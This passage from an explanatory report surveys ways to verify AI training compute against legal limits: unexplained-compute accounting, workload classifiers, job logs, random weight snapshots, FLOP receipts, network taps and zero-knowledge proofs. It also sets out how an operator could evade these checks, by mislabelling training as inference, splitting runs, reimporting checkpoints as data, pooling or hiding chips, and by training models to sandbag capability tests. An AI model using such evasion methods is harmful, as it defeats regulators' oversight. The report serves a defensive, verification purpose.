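The auditor should therefore carry unexplained compute forward alongside each model's running total, and add it up across all of an operator's sites. The last row also shows why a percentage tolerance is a poor choice. To keep unexplained compute below 10^25 FLOP in a window, the invented site can leave up to 7.9% of its chip-hours unexplained, but a site with 100,000 H100s can leave only 1.3%.

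If old remainders never expired, an operator with ordinary gaps in its logs would accumulate 10^26 FLOP of unexplained compute at the invented site in about five years. The auditor could then no longer confirm that the site had not trained a hidden model past the limit, but that wouldn't be evidence that it had. The pattern of the gaps helps distinguish an innocent remainder from a suspicious one. The 1.39 million chip-hours could be 643 chips missing from the logs for the whole window, or the entire site missing for three and a half days. Either would deserve more questions than the same number of chip-hours scattered over thousands of crashes and restarts, because scattered hours would be awkward to use for training.

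Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together, and that a verifier facing a well-resourced government may need to monitor even fairly small datacenters.

The sum also leaves out compute at any site missing from the list. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of a verification system, objected that the system would fail if a government and its companies could build datacenters without the verifier knowing. The author agreed that this problem was very important but treated it as out of scope. To address it, Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory and having inspectors count the chips already in datacenters and install cameras there.

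Outsiders can roughly check whether a list of a company's sites is complete by estimating the company's whole chip fleet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates OpenAI's fleet by converting the company's annual power figures into chips, assuming that each year's additions match the mix of chips Nvidia sold that year. Such an estimate might reveal a large datacenter missing from the list, but it is too rough to reveal a few thousand missing chips.

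### Equal compute, different work

Before subtracting the 8.00 million inference chip-hours, the auditor has to establish that they were inference. Heim and colleagues illustrate the problem with three scenarios in which a customer spends the same amount of compute on one large training run, on several small ones, or on running a finished model for users. At 40% utilisation, 8.00 million chip-hours come to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would exceed the European limit if spent on a single training run. Divided equally among ten unrelated models, it would put each at about a ninth of the limit. If the chips only ran finished models for users, none of it would be training compute.

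A large training run differs from other work in several ways that a datacenter operator can observe. Heim and colleagues expect it to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. They propose that cloud providers identify which of their clusters could train a leading model efficiently. Customers who want such a cluster would declare what they plan to run on it. The provider would compare the declaration with what it observes and investigate when the result is unclear.

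The best result Heim and colleagues cited in 2024 was 95% accuracy at telling apart ten kinds of AI model. They thought even a 5% error rate might be too high, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) got better results on the simpler question of whether a chip is training a model. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of Nvidia chip, including the H100 and the newer B200. Every second, they recorded nine readings that the chips already provide, such as power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to detect training from 30 seconds of readings at a time.

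The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of the training samples and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others, and 97.4% of the samples it flagged were training. It was more than 99% accurate on types of chip it had not been trained on. The method works partly because the extra computation in training shows up in the power readings.

If the 3.06% false-alarm rate held at the invented site, the classifier would wrongly flag about 29 million of the 960 million half-minute samples in the site's 8.00 million inference chip-hours. The auditor should therefore judge whole jobs rather than single samples. A job with 3% of its samples flagged is probably inference, and one with 99% flagged is probably training. This helps only if the errors are spread over many jobs. If the classifier consistently mislabels an unusual program as training, averaging over the job won't correct the error.

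Another reason for caution is that the largest test used eight chips, while M averages 11,111. However, Rahman and Tajdari found training on several chips easier to recognise, because the chips exchange data in characteristic patterns. The results also assume that the readings are genuine. The operator controls the software that reports them, so Rahman and Tajdari say their conclusions hold only if the hardware prevents forgery.

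Classifiers also depend on how researchers label the examples. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a classifier that Gargiulo and Kulp designed earlier the same year. The classifier first separates AI from other work, then training from inference. Each five-second sample counts as training only if it contains at least one complete optimiser step, the round of calculation that ends by updating the parameters. M processes about 1.8 million tokens per second, so a step of 16 million tokens, the largest that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, would take almost nine seconds. No five-second sample could contain a whole step, so none of M's work would count as training. An auditor would need longer samples for large runs.

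Average power isn't enough for this kind of sorting. *Minos* (2026), a study of how programs use power, compares a language model answering questions with LSMS, a materials-science program, on the same type of AMD chip. The language model pushed the chip above its rated power throughout the run, while LSMS left it near idle most of the time, with occasional large bursts. The study concludes that no single figure, whether average, median or peak, can characterise a program. An operator that keeps only daily averages may therefore be discarding the evidence an auditor needs.

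Scher and Thiergart suggest that an operator could avoid some of the sorting by dividing its inference chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. A group of 128 H100s can perform at most 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days of 16-bit arithmetic, less than a tenth of the European limit, whatever the workload. The auditor would have to inspect the connections but wouldn't need access to any code.

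### The log that Dean and Larsen propose

Classifiers can't distinguish a model writing training data from a model answering users, because both do the same kind of work. The difference affects the legal total, since European rules count the compute used to write training data, so the auditor has to find out where the output went.

Dean and Larsen want AI companies to keep a database that includes the chips' other work. Each entry would give the type of chip, the time and the chip-hours used, along with details specific to the kind of work.

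| Kind of work | Further details |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code and datasets, the jobs and AI agents it started, and the agent that started it |
| Inference for customers | Account, model, number of tokens, transcript, and whether the output feeds into training |
| Inference inside the company | The same, plus any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring for misuse | Owner, model, number of tokens, transcript, and the work it monitors |

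The company would leave out transcripts of conversations that it had promised customers not to keep.

Suppose the log showed that a quarter of the invented site's inference produced training data for M. Those 2.00 million chip-hours would add at most 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP to M's total, about a fifth of the figure for the training run. It is less clear whether a law should count answers that a developer generated for paying customers and only later used for training, because the developer would have generated them anyway. Dean and Larsen put these answers in a separate category, which would let a regulator include or exclude them.

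The log would need some changes before an auditor could use it to check a FLOP limit. Entries for research and development, which include training runs, have no separate field for the model. The company would have to add one, along with fields for each job's starting checkpoint and utilisation. Otherwise the auditor would have to work out from the code which jobs belonged to the same model.

The company would then sort its work by whether it makes AI more capable, using both AI and human judgement. It would also estimate how much of its compute was idle, counting spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use. In one example, 64% of the compute goes to research that improves capabilities, 4% to other research, 19% to customers, 4% to monitoring and 7% to idle chips. The other 2% is customer inference that the company also uses for training.

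The company would publish the result along with its methods, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and an estimated error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects it had classed as not improving capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If one mislabelled project used 10% of the compute in that class, 30 independent draws would include it about 96% of the time. If it used 1%, they would include it about 26% of the time. In either case, a reader would still have to recognise from the description that the label was wrong.

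A third-party auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to include the disclosure first in the safety frameworks that California's Senate Bill 53 requires, and later in financial reports or another channel with real penalties for false statements. They hope this would lead chief executives and boards to check the figures themselves.

Dean and Larsen don't consider this basic version reliable enough to verify a slowdown in AI development. They estimate that a proposed scheme with stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. That would be accurate enough to show whether a company had cut its research from 66% of its compute to 20%.

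It would be much less useful for checking a limit on one model. If the 6% refers to all of a company's compute, a company with a million H100s could misclassify 130 million chip-hours in 90 days. At the 16-bit peak rate, that is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than four times the American limit. At the invented site, 6% of the chip-hours could supply only 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Adding up different types of chip

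Dean and Larsen would convert all chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and publish the conversion ratios. This works for comparing shares of a company's compute, but it can distort a FLOP total because the right ratio depends on the number format. An A100 performs 32% as many operations per second as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The H100 runs twice as fast in 8-bit floating point, which the A100 doesn't support, so the ratio falls to 16%.

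If an auditor converted a million unexplained A100 hours to H100-equivalent hours at 32% and then applied the H100's 8-bit peak, the result would be 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but the chips could have performed only 1.1 × 10^24. As with a declared run, the auditor can avoid this overestimate by calculating compute separately for each type of chip.

### Cloud providers and developers' auditors

Many developers rent their chips. OpenAI reportedly gets most of its compute through long-term cloud contracts, according to Epoch AI. In such cases, the developer and the cloud provider each hold part of the records about the developer.

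| Question | Cloud provider | Developer's auditor |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips did the developer rent here, and for how long? | Knows from its own bills | Can ask for the bills |
| How much power and network traffic did the work use? | Can measure it | Depends on what the developer or provider shares |
| Which model was each job training, and from which checkpoint? | Usually can't see | Can check the job log and code |
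| Did the output of inference go into training? | Usually can't see | Can check the job log and datasets |
| What did the developer run at other providers? | Can't see | Can see whatever the developer declares |

The provider's bills supply the total in step 1, and the developer's job log supplies the uses to subtract in step 2. Heim and colleagues consider it very hard or impossible for a customer to alter the billing data, so the bills are a good check on the log. If the invented site belonged to a cloud provider and the developer left a job out of its log, the bill would still include that job's chip-hours, and they would appear in the remainder.

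When a developer uses several providers, someone has to add up the chip hours that each provider can't explain. Suppose three providers each rent it 10 million H100 hours in a window, and each can verify that 8 million of them were used for inference. The 2 million unexplained hours at one provider could supply at most 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit, which is below the European limit. The unexplained hours at all three could supply 2.1 × 10^25, more than twice the limit. The providers also meter data entering and leaving their clusters, so heavy traffic between two providers could suggest that their chips were working on the same training run.

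Adding up a customer's compute requires knowing which accounts belong to that customer. This is harder when there are many places to rent chips, and Epoch AI counts at least dozens of smaller AI cloud companies besides the well-known ones. Heim and colleagues note that customers can falsify much of the information they give when opening an account. They suggest borrowing the checks that banks make on high-risk clients, which can include finding out who ultimately owns a company. Few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model, so providers could practically check each of them thoroughly.

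The United States has begun to require some of this for export control. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a rule of 16 November 2026 on datacenters abroad that rent chips to Chinese companies. Suppliers need a licence to send chips to a datacenter that gives such companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The rule classifies customers by their ultimate parent company and covers intermediaries that knowingly serve Chinese firms. It treats a datacenter as potentially in violation if its operator won't answer questions about its customers.

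At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the rule covers customers far too small to pass that limit in one window. It addresses who uses the chips, and an auditor would still have to find out what they are used for. A similar presumption would be useful in a compute audit, where chip-hours that a provider refuses to explain would stay in the remainder.

A developer that owns its datacenters has no outside provider to contradict it. Heim and colleagues point out that a developer and a closely linked provider have similar reasons to misreport, and suggest whistleblower protections and direct inspections by the regulator. For such sites, the auditor could take the chip count in step 1 from an inspection or from the chip maker's sales records.

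### What each record gives away

Companies have good reasons to protect many of these records, so an auditor should start with the ones that reveal least. Billing totals show roughly how much a developer spends and when it is expanding. Competitors would like to have that information, but the provider already has it, and the auditor can't do the calculation without the totals.

Rahman and Tajdari consider power and temperature readings compatible with privacy because the readings contain no text, code or parameters. More detailed physical measurements can reveal more. Rahman and Tajdari cite an experiment in which researchers worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. Readings taken once a second probably reveal much less, so a verifier should collect them no more often than the classifier needs.

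A job log is more sensitive, because it can reveal unreleased models and which research ideas a company is pursuing. It is also the only record in this group that links chip-hours to a particular model, so an "at most" claim is hard to check without it. A company could give the full log to an auditor bound by confidentiality and send the regulator only the totals. Heim and colleagues similarly suggest that cloud providers report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

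Code and datasets are trade secrets, and cloud providers normally don't inspect them, so the auditor could ask to see them only for jobs large enough to affect the result. A job of 10,000 chip-hours on H100s can add at most 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP in 16-bit, which rarely justifies inspecting its code. The auditor still needs to know which checkpoint each small job started from, in case hundreds of them continued training the same model.

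Transcripts are the least worthwhile records to collect. They may contain users' private conversations, and to check a limit on training compute, the auditor needs to know only how many tokens the model generated and whether those tokens were used in training. Transcripts are more useful to Dean and Larsen, who want to know whether work inside the company improved its AI.

Technology could make the more sensitive checks less intrusive. The H100 has a trusted execution environment, a protected mode in which a customer can prove something about a job without showing the provider its code or data. Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that developers might eventually use it to prove how much compute a job took, but nobody had fully tested such methods in ordinary commercial use. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a separate computer system for audits,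 which would examine the operator's records and release only a statement in a format both sides had agreed on beforehand. For the invented site, that statement could contain only M's total and the number of unexplained chip-hours.

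## Checking an operator who may falsify the records

An operator writes most of the records used to estimate compute. It runs the job scheduler, the training software and the program that collects the chips' readings, so it could label a training run as inference in all three and keep the totals consistent. At the invented site, the 8.00 million chip-hours recorded as inference could be a second training run, and the unexplained remainder would still be 1.39 million. To catch this, a verifier needs evidence that the operator can't rewrite afterwards.

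The designs below are mostly meant for what cryptographers call a covert adversary, an operator that cheats only if it can still appear to comply. The verifier only has to make cheating risky enough to deter such an operator, not impossible.

### Random snapshots of the model

During training, each chip's memory holds a piece of the model, whose parameters result from all the training so far. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes using these parameters as evidence. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would briefly stop the chip, copy the parameters to the operator's storage and calculate a hash, the same kind of digital fingerprint that can identify a checkpoint. The firmware would keep the hash on the chip or send it to a server that the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because otherwise the operator could load a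 fake model just before each snapshot.

The operator would also keep a transcript of every training run, with its settings, its data in order and regular checkpoints. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the operator would have to produce a transcript that leads to the hashed parameters. The verifier would re-run a few short stretches of the training and check that each one ends close to the next checkpoint. The transcript gives the model's size and the number of tokens, so the verifier could calculate the total FLOP with the parameter formula. These checks would run on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so the verifier would never see the data or the parameters.

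The transcript check is the weakest part, because no known method reliably detects a fake transcript. Researchers have fooled earlier versions of the check, which were meant to prove who had trained a model. An operator hiding a violation is harder to catch, since it knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more compute on a fake than it spent on the original run. Shavit suggests that the operator log a hash of its settings and data before training starts, when it can't yet know what the snapshots will contain. That doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where much of the data doesn't exist until the model produces it.

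A simpler trick is to report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random parameters generated from a short, known seed. A trained checkpoint would fail that test, so the operator would also have to produce the transcript of the earlier training, which shows how much compute had already gone into the checkpoint.

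### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run and logged a snapshot of it. Shavit calculates how many chips they have to sample in each inspection period:

s ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − [H / (a × T × C)] × [1 − e^(−f × T_m)]) × (T_m / T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each period | To be calculated |
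| p | Chance of catching the run that the verifier wants | 90% |
| H | Limit in FLOP (not the peak rate, as in earlier formulas) | 1.27 × 10^26 |
| a | FLOP that one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 |
| T | Length of the run, in days | 365 |
| C | Chips the operator owns | 100,000 |
| f | Snapshots per chip per day, on average | 0.1 |
| T_m | Days between inspections | 30 |

The formula is easier to follow in steps:

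1. To perform H operations in T days, the operator needs at least H / (a × T) chips, which here is about 4,030 H100s.
2. A chip picked at random from the operator's 100,000 has a 4.0% chance of being one of them.
3. With one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip has a 95% chance of logging at least one in 30 days. This is the term 1 − e^(−f × T_m).
4. Each inspection therefore has a 3.8% chance of finding evidence.
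5. After 59 inspections, the chance that all of them have failed is down to about 10%.

Shavit rounds this up to 60 chips a year, or about five a month. (The caption of his table gives T as 30 days, but the figures in it match a year-long run with monthly inspections.)

| Size of run (FLOP) | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
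| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Sampling works much better for large runs because they occupy more chips. For a run the size of GPT-3, the 2020 language model in the first row, inspectors would have to check about a quarter of all the chips every year.

The example assumes that every chip runs at 10^15 FLOP/s without pause. This is cautious about utilisation, since a real run at 40% utilisation would need about 10,000 chips and the verifier would need only 23 inspections. But it doesn't allow for faster number formats. At the H100's 8-bit peak, about 2,000 chips would be enough, and the verifier would need 118 inspections.

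An operator gains little by using fewer chips for longer. Each inspection is less likely to succeed, but the run lasts through more inspections, and Shavit finds that the two effects nearly cancel. Even stretching a run to 100 times its length lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Spreading the work over more chips for a shorter time doesn't help either, because the total number of snapshots stays the same and more chips hold one.

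### Runs just over the limit

The 90% detection probability applies only to runs of at least 2H. A snapshot taken before the model reaches H is not evidence of a violation, because the operator could have stopped training there. A run that ends shortly after H therefore leaves very few incriminating snapshots. For this reason, Shavit calculates the chance of catching a second stretch of H operations, where T is the length of that stretch. The 60 inspections in the example give a 90% chance of detecting a model of 2.54 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the nominal limit.

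A smaller excess produces fewer incriminating snapshots, which lowers the chance of detection. If the excess is a share x of H, and the run's speed and the inspections stay the same, the chance of detection by the end of the run is about 1 − 0.1^x.

| Total for the model | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1.1 H | 21% |
| 1.2 H | 37% |
| 1.5 H | 68% |
| 2 H | 90% |

The snapshots stay in the chips' logs, so later inspections could still find them. But an operator that exceeded the limit by 10% would probably go undetected for some time.

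Shavit's remedy is to set H at half the limit. For the American limit of 10^26 FLOP, this makes the target count 5 × 10^25, compared with 7.7 × 10^25 under a 30% error margin. If the count taken from a transcript is uncertain by 5%, the target count drops to about 4.8 × 10^25. At a site with 16,384 H100s, halving H raises the number of inspections from 12 to 24 a year under the American limit, and from 125 to 250 under the European limit of 10^25.

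The lower target count also affects honest developers. A model with a lawful total of 7 × 10^25 FLOP would leave the same kind of snapshot as one on its way past 10^26. The snapshot can't count as a violation, so the verifier would have to follow that model until its training ended. A law could support this by requiring developers to report any model that passes half the limit. Shavit also doubts that it matters much if a verifier misses a total less than twice the limit, since models improve slowly with extra compute. That is reasonable for a verifier worried about dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't help one who has to apply a fixed limit.

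### FLOP receipts between chips

The chips could also record their total compute, so that the verifier doesn't have to work it out from snapshots showing that a chip worked on a certain model. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much simpler processor. This "guarantee processor" would monitor everything that goes in and out of the chip and sign statements about it. Opening the enclosure would erase the signing key.

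Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain how such processors could count FLOP across a whole cluster:

1. The operator switches each chip off and on again to clear its memory. The guarantee processor gives the chip a new session number and sets its count to zero.
2. The processor adds up the operations that its own chip performs.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches its log, which lists every chip that contributed to the data and that chip's count.
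4. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher count.

The log has to list each chip separately to avoid counting work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, A would receive a count of 3,000, add its own 2,000 again and report 5,000. With separate entries, the log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct 3,000. A log for a million chips takes up only about 30 megabytes.

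When a model leaves the cluster, it is accompanied by a signed certificate containing the log. This would solve the earlier problem of two sites continuing training from the same checkpoint. The entries for the shared checkpoint have the same session numbers in both certificates, so they count only once when the developer merges the results.

An operator could hide training compute by saving a half-trained model outside the system and bringing it back as ordinary "data". Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could check where incoming data came from, or that the system could accept only data that has existed for some time. If each run may use at most 10^26 FLOP and outside data must wait three months, ten sequential runs totalling 10^27 FLOP would take at least 30 months. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter without delay, but the system would log them so that they couldn't add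 up unnoticed.

The resulting total isn't quite the one in any law. It includes all the work that could have influenced the model, such as recomputed activations and the training of a teacher whose text the model learned from. For model Q, whose European total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, the receipts would come to at least 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. They could also miss work that the European rules include. If a chip generates samples that the developer discards, and never sends anything on, its work doesn't reach the model's log. A regulator could still use the receipts as an upper bound on most of the work, but the operator would need other records to show what to subtract.

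The count is also only as accurate as the measurement on each chip. The guarantee processor could read performance counters, inspect the programs the chip runs, or estimate operations from power. Estimates from power are much less exact, as the tests on two V100s showed.

Petrie and Aarne describe a design and a plan to build it for $10 million to $100 million. The only prototype they mention measures a chip's power from outside. If the hardware proves easy to add to existing chips, they expect deployment within two to four years. If chip makers have to build it into new chips, Petrie and Aarne estimate that it will be 3.7 to 7.9 years before those chips replace the older ones in leading AI development.

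### Network taps and re-run samples

The chip makers are a problem for both designs if the parties are rival states. China and the United States would each have little reason to trust firmware signed by a company from the other country. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* instead proposes recording what travels between the machines, so each side needs to trust only its own computers and some simple optical parts that both can inspect.

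A network tap copies the light passing through a fibre. In this design, taps around a group of servers would hash all traffic in and out and send the hashes to both sides. The operator would keep the traffic and list what each part was, such as an answer to a user or a file transfer. If the operator later changed the records, they would no longer match the hashes.

The verifier would then pick hashes at random and ask for the records behind them. At least three computers inside the operator's building, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, would re-run the recorded work and compare their results. The verifier would receive only an agreed verdict. The operator would fail if it couldn't produce a record that matches the hash. If the re-run gave a different output, or the three computers disagreed, the two sides would have to investigate.

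Random checks can put an upper bound on the share of work that is falsely described. If the share of false records is q, the chance that n checks find at least one is 1 − (1 − q)^n. A verifier that finds nothing wrong in 300 checks can be 95% confident that q is below 1%, and 3,000 clean checks lower that bound to 0.1%. According to the draft, the number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the fleet. But fleet size matters when the limit is in FLOP, as with any percentage tolerance, because the same percentage of a larger fleet's work is more FLOP. The table assumes a 90-day window, 16-bit arithmetic at the peak rate, and records sampled in proportion to their chip-hours.

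| Clean checks | Invented site | 100,000 H100s | 1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 3,000 | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

At the invented site, 300 clean checks would cap falsely labelled work at about an eighth of the European limit. With a million chips, the same 300 checks would cap it at three-quarters of the American limit. The figures also assume that a check always detects a false record.

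Re-running a computation exactly is hard because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round the result differently. The operator would have to record the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests each chip handled at once. The draft's author has reproduced the rounding exactly for a model with 4 billion parameters, about a hundredth of M's size.

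Training is also harder to monitor than inference. A few hundred chips can run a finished model by themselves, so only text and files need to pass through the tap. To monitor a training run, the verifier would have to draw the boundary around the whole cluster or sample the very fast links inside it. Engineers are still studying whether ordinary optical splitters work at those speeds.

Some of the technology is already in use. The operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to tap and time-stamp its network traffic. But nobody has built the complete system, and the draft lists open problems, including how to supply the taps with power securely. It also leaves open how to respond to a mismatch, which could come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray. If the verifier excuses mismatches too readily, cheating can go undetected, but an agreement that treats every fault as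 a violation won't last long.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An operator could in principle use one to prove that a training run followed a declared procedure and stayed below 10^26 FLOP, while keeping its data, its parameters and even the model's design secret. None of that material would have to pass through a computer the verifier controls.

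The obstacle is the amount of computation a proof requires. The fastest published system takes about 13 minutes on an A100 to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Another takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning on a model of that size. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 preprint by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, quotes an estimate that proving a training run takes about 500,000 times as much work as the training. At that ratio, a proof for M's 24.00 million chip-hours would occupy the whole invented site for about 84,000 years. Existing systems also prove a whole-number version of the calculation, which differs slightly from the floating-point arithmetic that the chips performed.

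In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the operator publishes hashes of the model's design, starting parameters and data before training, and hashes of intermediate results at every step. Network taps provide independent evidence that the steps took place. The auditor then challenges random steps. The operator repeats each challenged step on its own chips and proves only randomly chosen parts of the calculation. The researchers think the overhead for the training run could be about 2% to 10%.

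| Source of the cost | Share of training cost |
|---|---|
| Making the chips' arithmetic exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% |
| Storing recent parameters | Under 0.1% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable with the factor of 500,000, because they leave out the work of producing the proofs. They are estimates for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, partly based on tests with a much smaller model on eight H100s. The storage figure assumes that the operator keeps only the last 100 steps. At 16 million tokens per step, M would take about 890,000 steps, and storing its parameters after each one would fill roughly 700,000 terabytes. The operator would have to recreate old steps from checkpoints to let the auditor challenge any step of the run.

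The design covers only the pre-training of dense models. It doesn't yet handle mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning or training spread over several datacenters, all of which matter for the models the laws are aimed at. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and expect a proof of concept in about 36 months. They expect purpose-built verification chips to take six to ten years, much longer than Petrie and Aarne do. Each group is more optimistic about its own design, and neither has a working system yet to support its forecast.

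| Design | What it would show about the total | What the parties must trust | What the verifier learns | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots | Whether sampled chips worked on a run past H | Firmware, the list of chips and a shared cluster | Hashes, and whether the checks passed | Design, with no reliable transcript check |
| FLOP receipts | An upper bound on most of the work behind a model | The second processor, its enclosure and their supply chain | At least "below X FLOP" | Design, with a power-measuring prototype |
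| Network taps | That false records make up less than a small share of the work | Their own computers, optical parts and physical guards | Hashes and an agreed verdict | Some parts on sale, no complete system |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That sampled steps followed the declared procedure | The mathematics and the network taps | Hashes, and that the statement is true | Tested on inference and single fine-tuning steps |

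### Whether a verified total is enough

The draft proposing the network-tap design questions whether a FLOP total is worth so much effort. It calls aggregate figures, such as a model's training compute or the share of chips used for training, "not sufficient against covert AI development or deployment". It predicts that rival states will want more specific rules, which might require them to register every model, deploy only approved ones, ban certain uses and keep a model's written reasoning readable to people. A total would reveal almost nothing about whether states were following these rules, so the draft calls for evidence that identifies every pass through a model.

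Others would start with the total. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say the immediate use of their proofs is to enforce compute thresholds. Petrie and colleagues describe a compute limit as a simple way for states to promise that they won't build more capable models for a while. They consider verified tests of a model's abilities a more sophisticated guarantee. But nobody yet knows how to stop a developer from training a model to deliberately do badly on these tests, a weakness that a FLOP count doesn't have.

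The two sides are partly talking about different rules. The total is what a verifier needs to check a limit on training compute, but even an accurate total won't help enforce a ban on using an approved model for fraud. The objection is strongest for covert development, because a perfect total for M doesn't show whether a second model was trained, and even the unexplained-compute method can rule out only runs larger than the remainder.

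The practical difference is also smaller than it looks, because all four designs need detailed evidence from the chips or the network, such as snapshots, logs or hashes of traffic, to verify a total against an operator that forges its records. The dispute is mostly over how much of that evidence the verifier may examine and for what purpose. Starting with the total seems sensible, since it reveals little and operators are more likely to accept it. But the parties should keep the underlying records in a form that later rules could use, because traffic can't be recorded after the fact.

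### Undeclared chips and pooled chips

None of these designs can detect work on a chip that the verifier doesn't know about. In Shavit's formula, C includes only the listed chips, so inspectors would never select a hidden one. At 40% utilisation, about 8,000 hidden H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in a year, and 800 could perform 10^25. If the operator could smuggle a checkpoint trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP out of a monitored site, those 800 chips could also take it past the American limit.

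Like Scher and Thiergart, Shavit would track chips from the factory, and he would keep a directory of their owners. He considers this feasible because fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make suitable chips in 2023. If chips went missing on the way to a buyer, the last holder would be responsible. The random inspections would help keep the directory accurate, since an operator has to present the exact chip the inspectors ask for. If the operator had secretly moved 5% of its chips elsewhere, 60 inspections would have a 95% chance of selecting at least one of them.

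Older chips are harder to deal with because companies had already sold hundreds of thousands by 2023, many without the security features the design needs, and governments may not be able to find them all. About 25,000 A100s at 40% utilisation could perform 10^26 FLOP in a year. Shavit accepts that such chips set a minimum size for the runs a verifier can detect, and hopes they will matter less as newer chips get faster. He would also exempt some known chips, such as those used for climate modelling, because their firmware can't easily distinguish that work from training. A verifier should count the exempt chips towards the site's unexplained compute.

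Several owners could also pool their chips. Suppose ten companies each own 100,000 H100s and contribute 403 of them to the run in the example. A verifier that audits only one company, with the usual 60 inspections, has a 20% chance of detecting the run. If it makes 60 inspections at each of the ten companies, the chance returns to 90%. Pooling therefore works only if the verifier leaves some owners out, which is a real danger when a government directs its companies to cooperate.

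For an agreement between states, Shavit would treat all the chips in the world as belonging to one owner. He estimates that with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP with 90% probability would take 232,000 inspections a year. At 1,000 inspections per inspector, that means 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Ten million was more than five times the world's stock of such chips in 2022. The number of inspections grows in proportion to both the number of chips and their speed.
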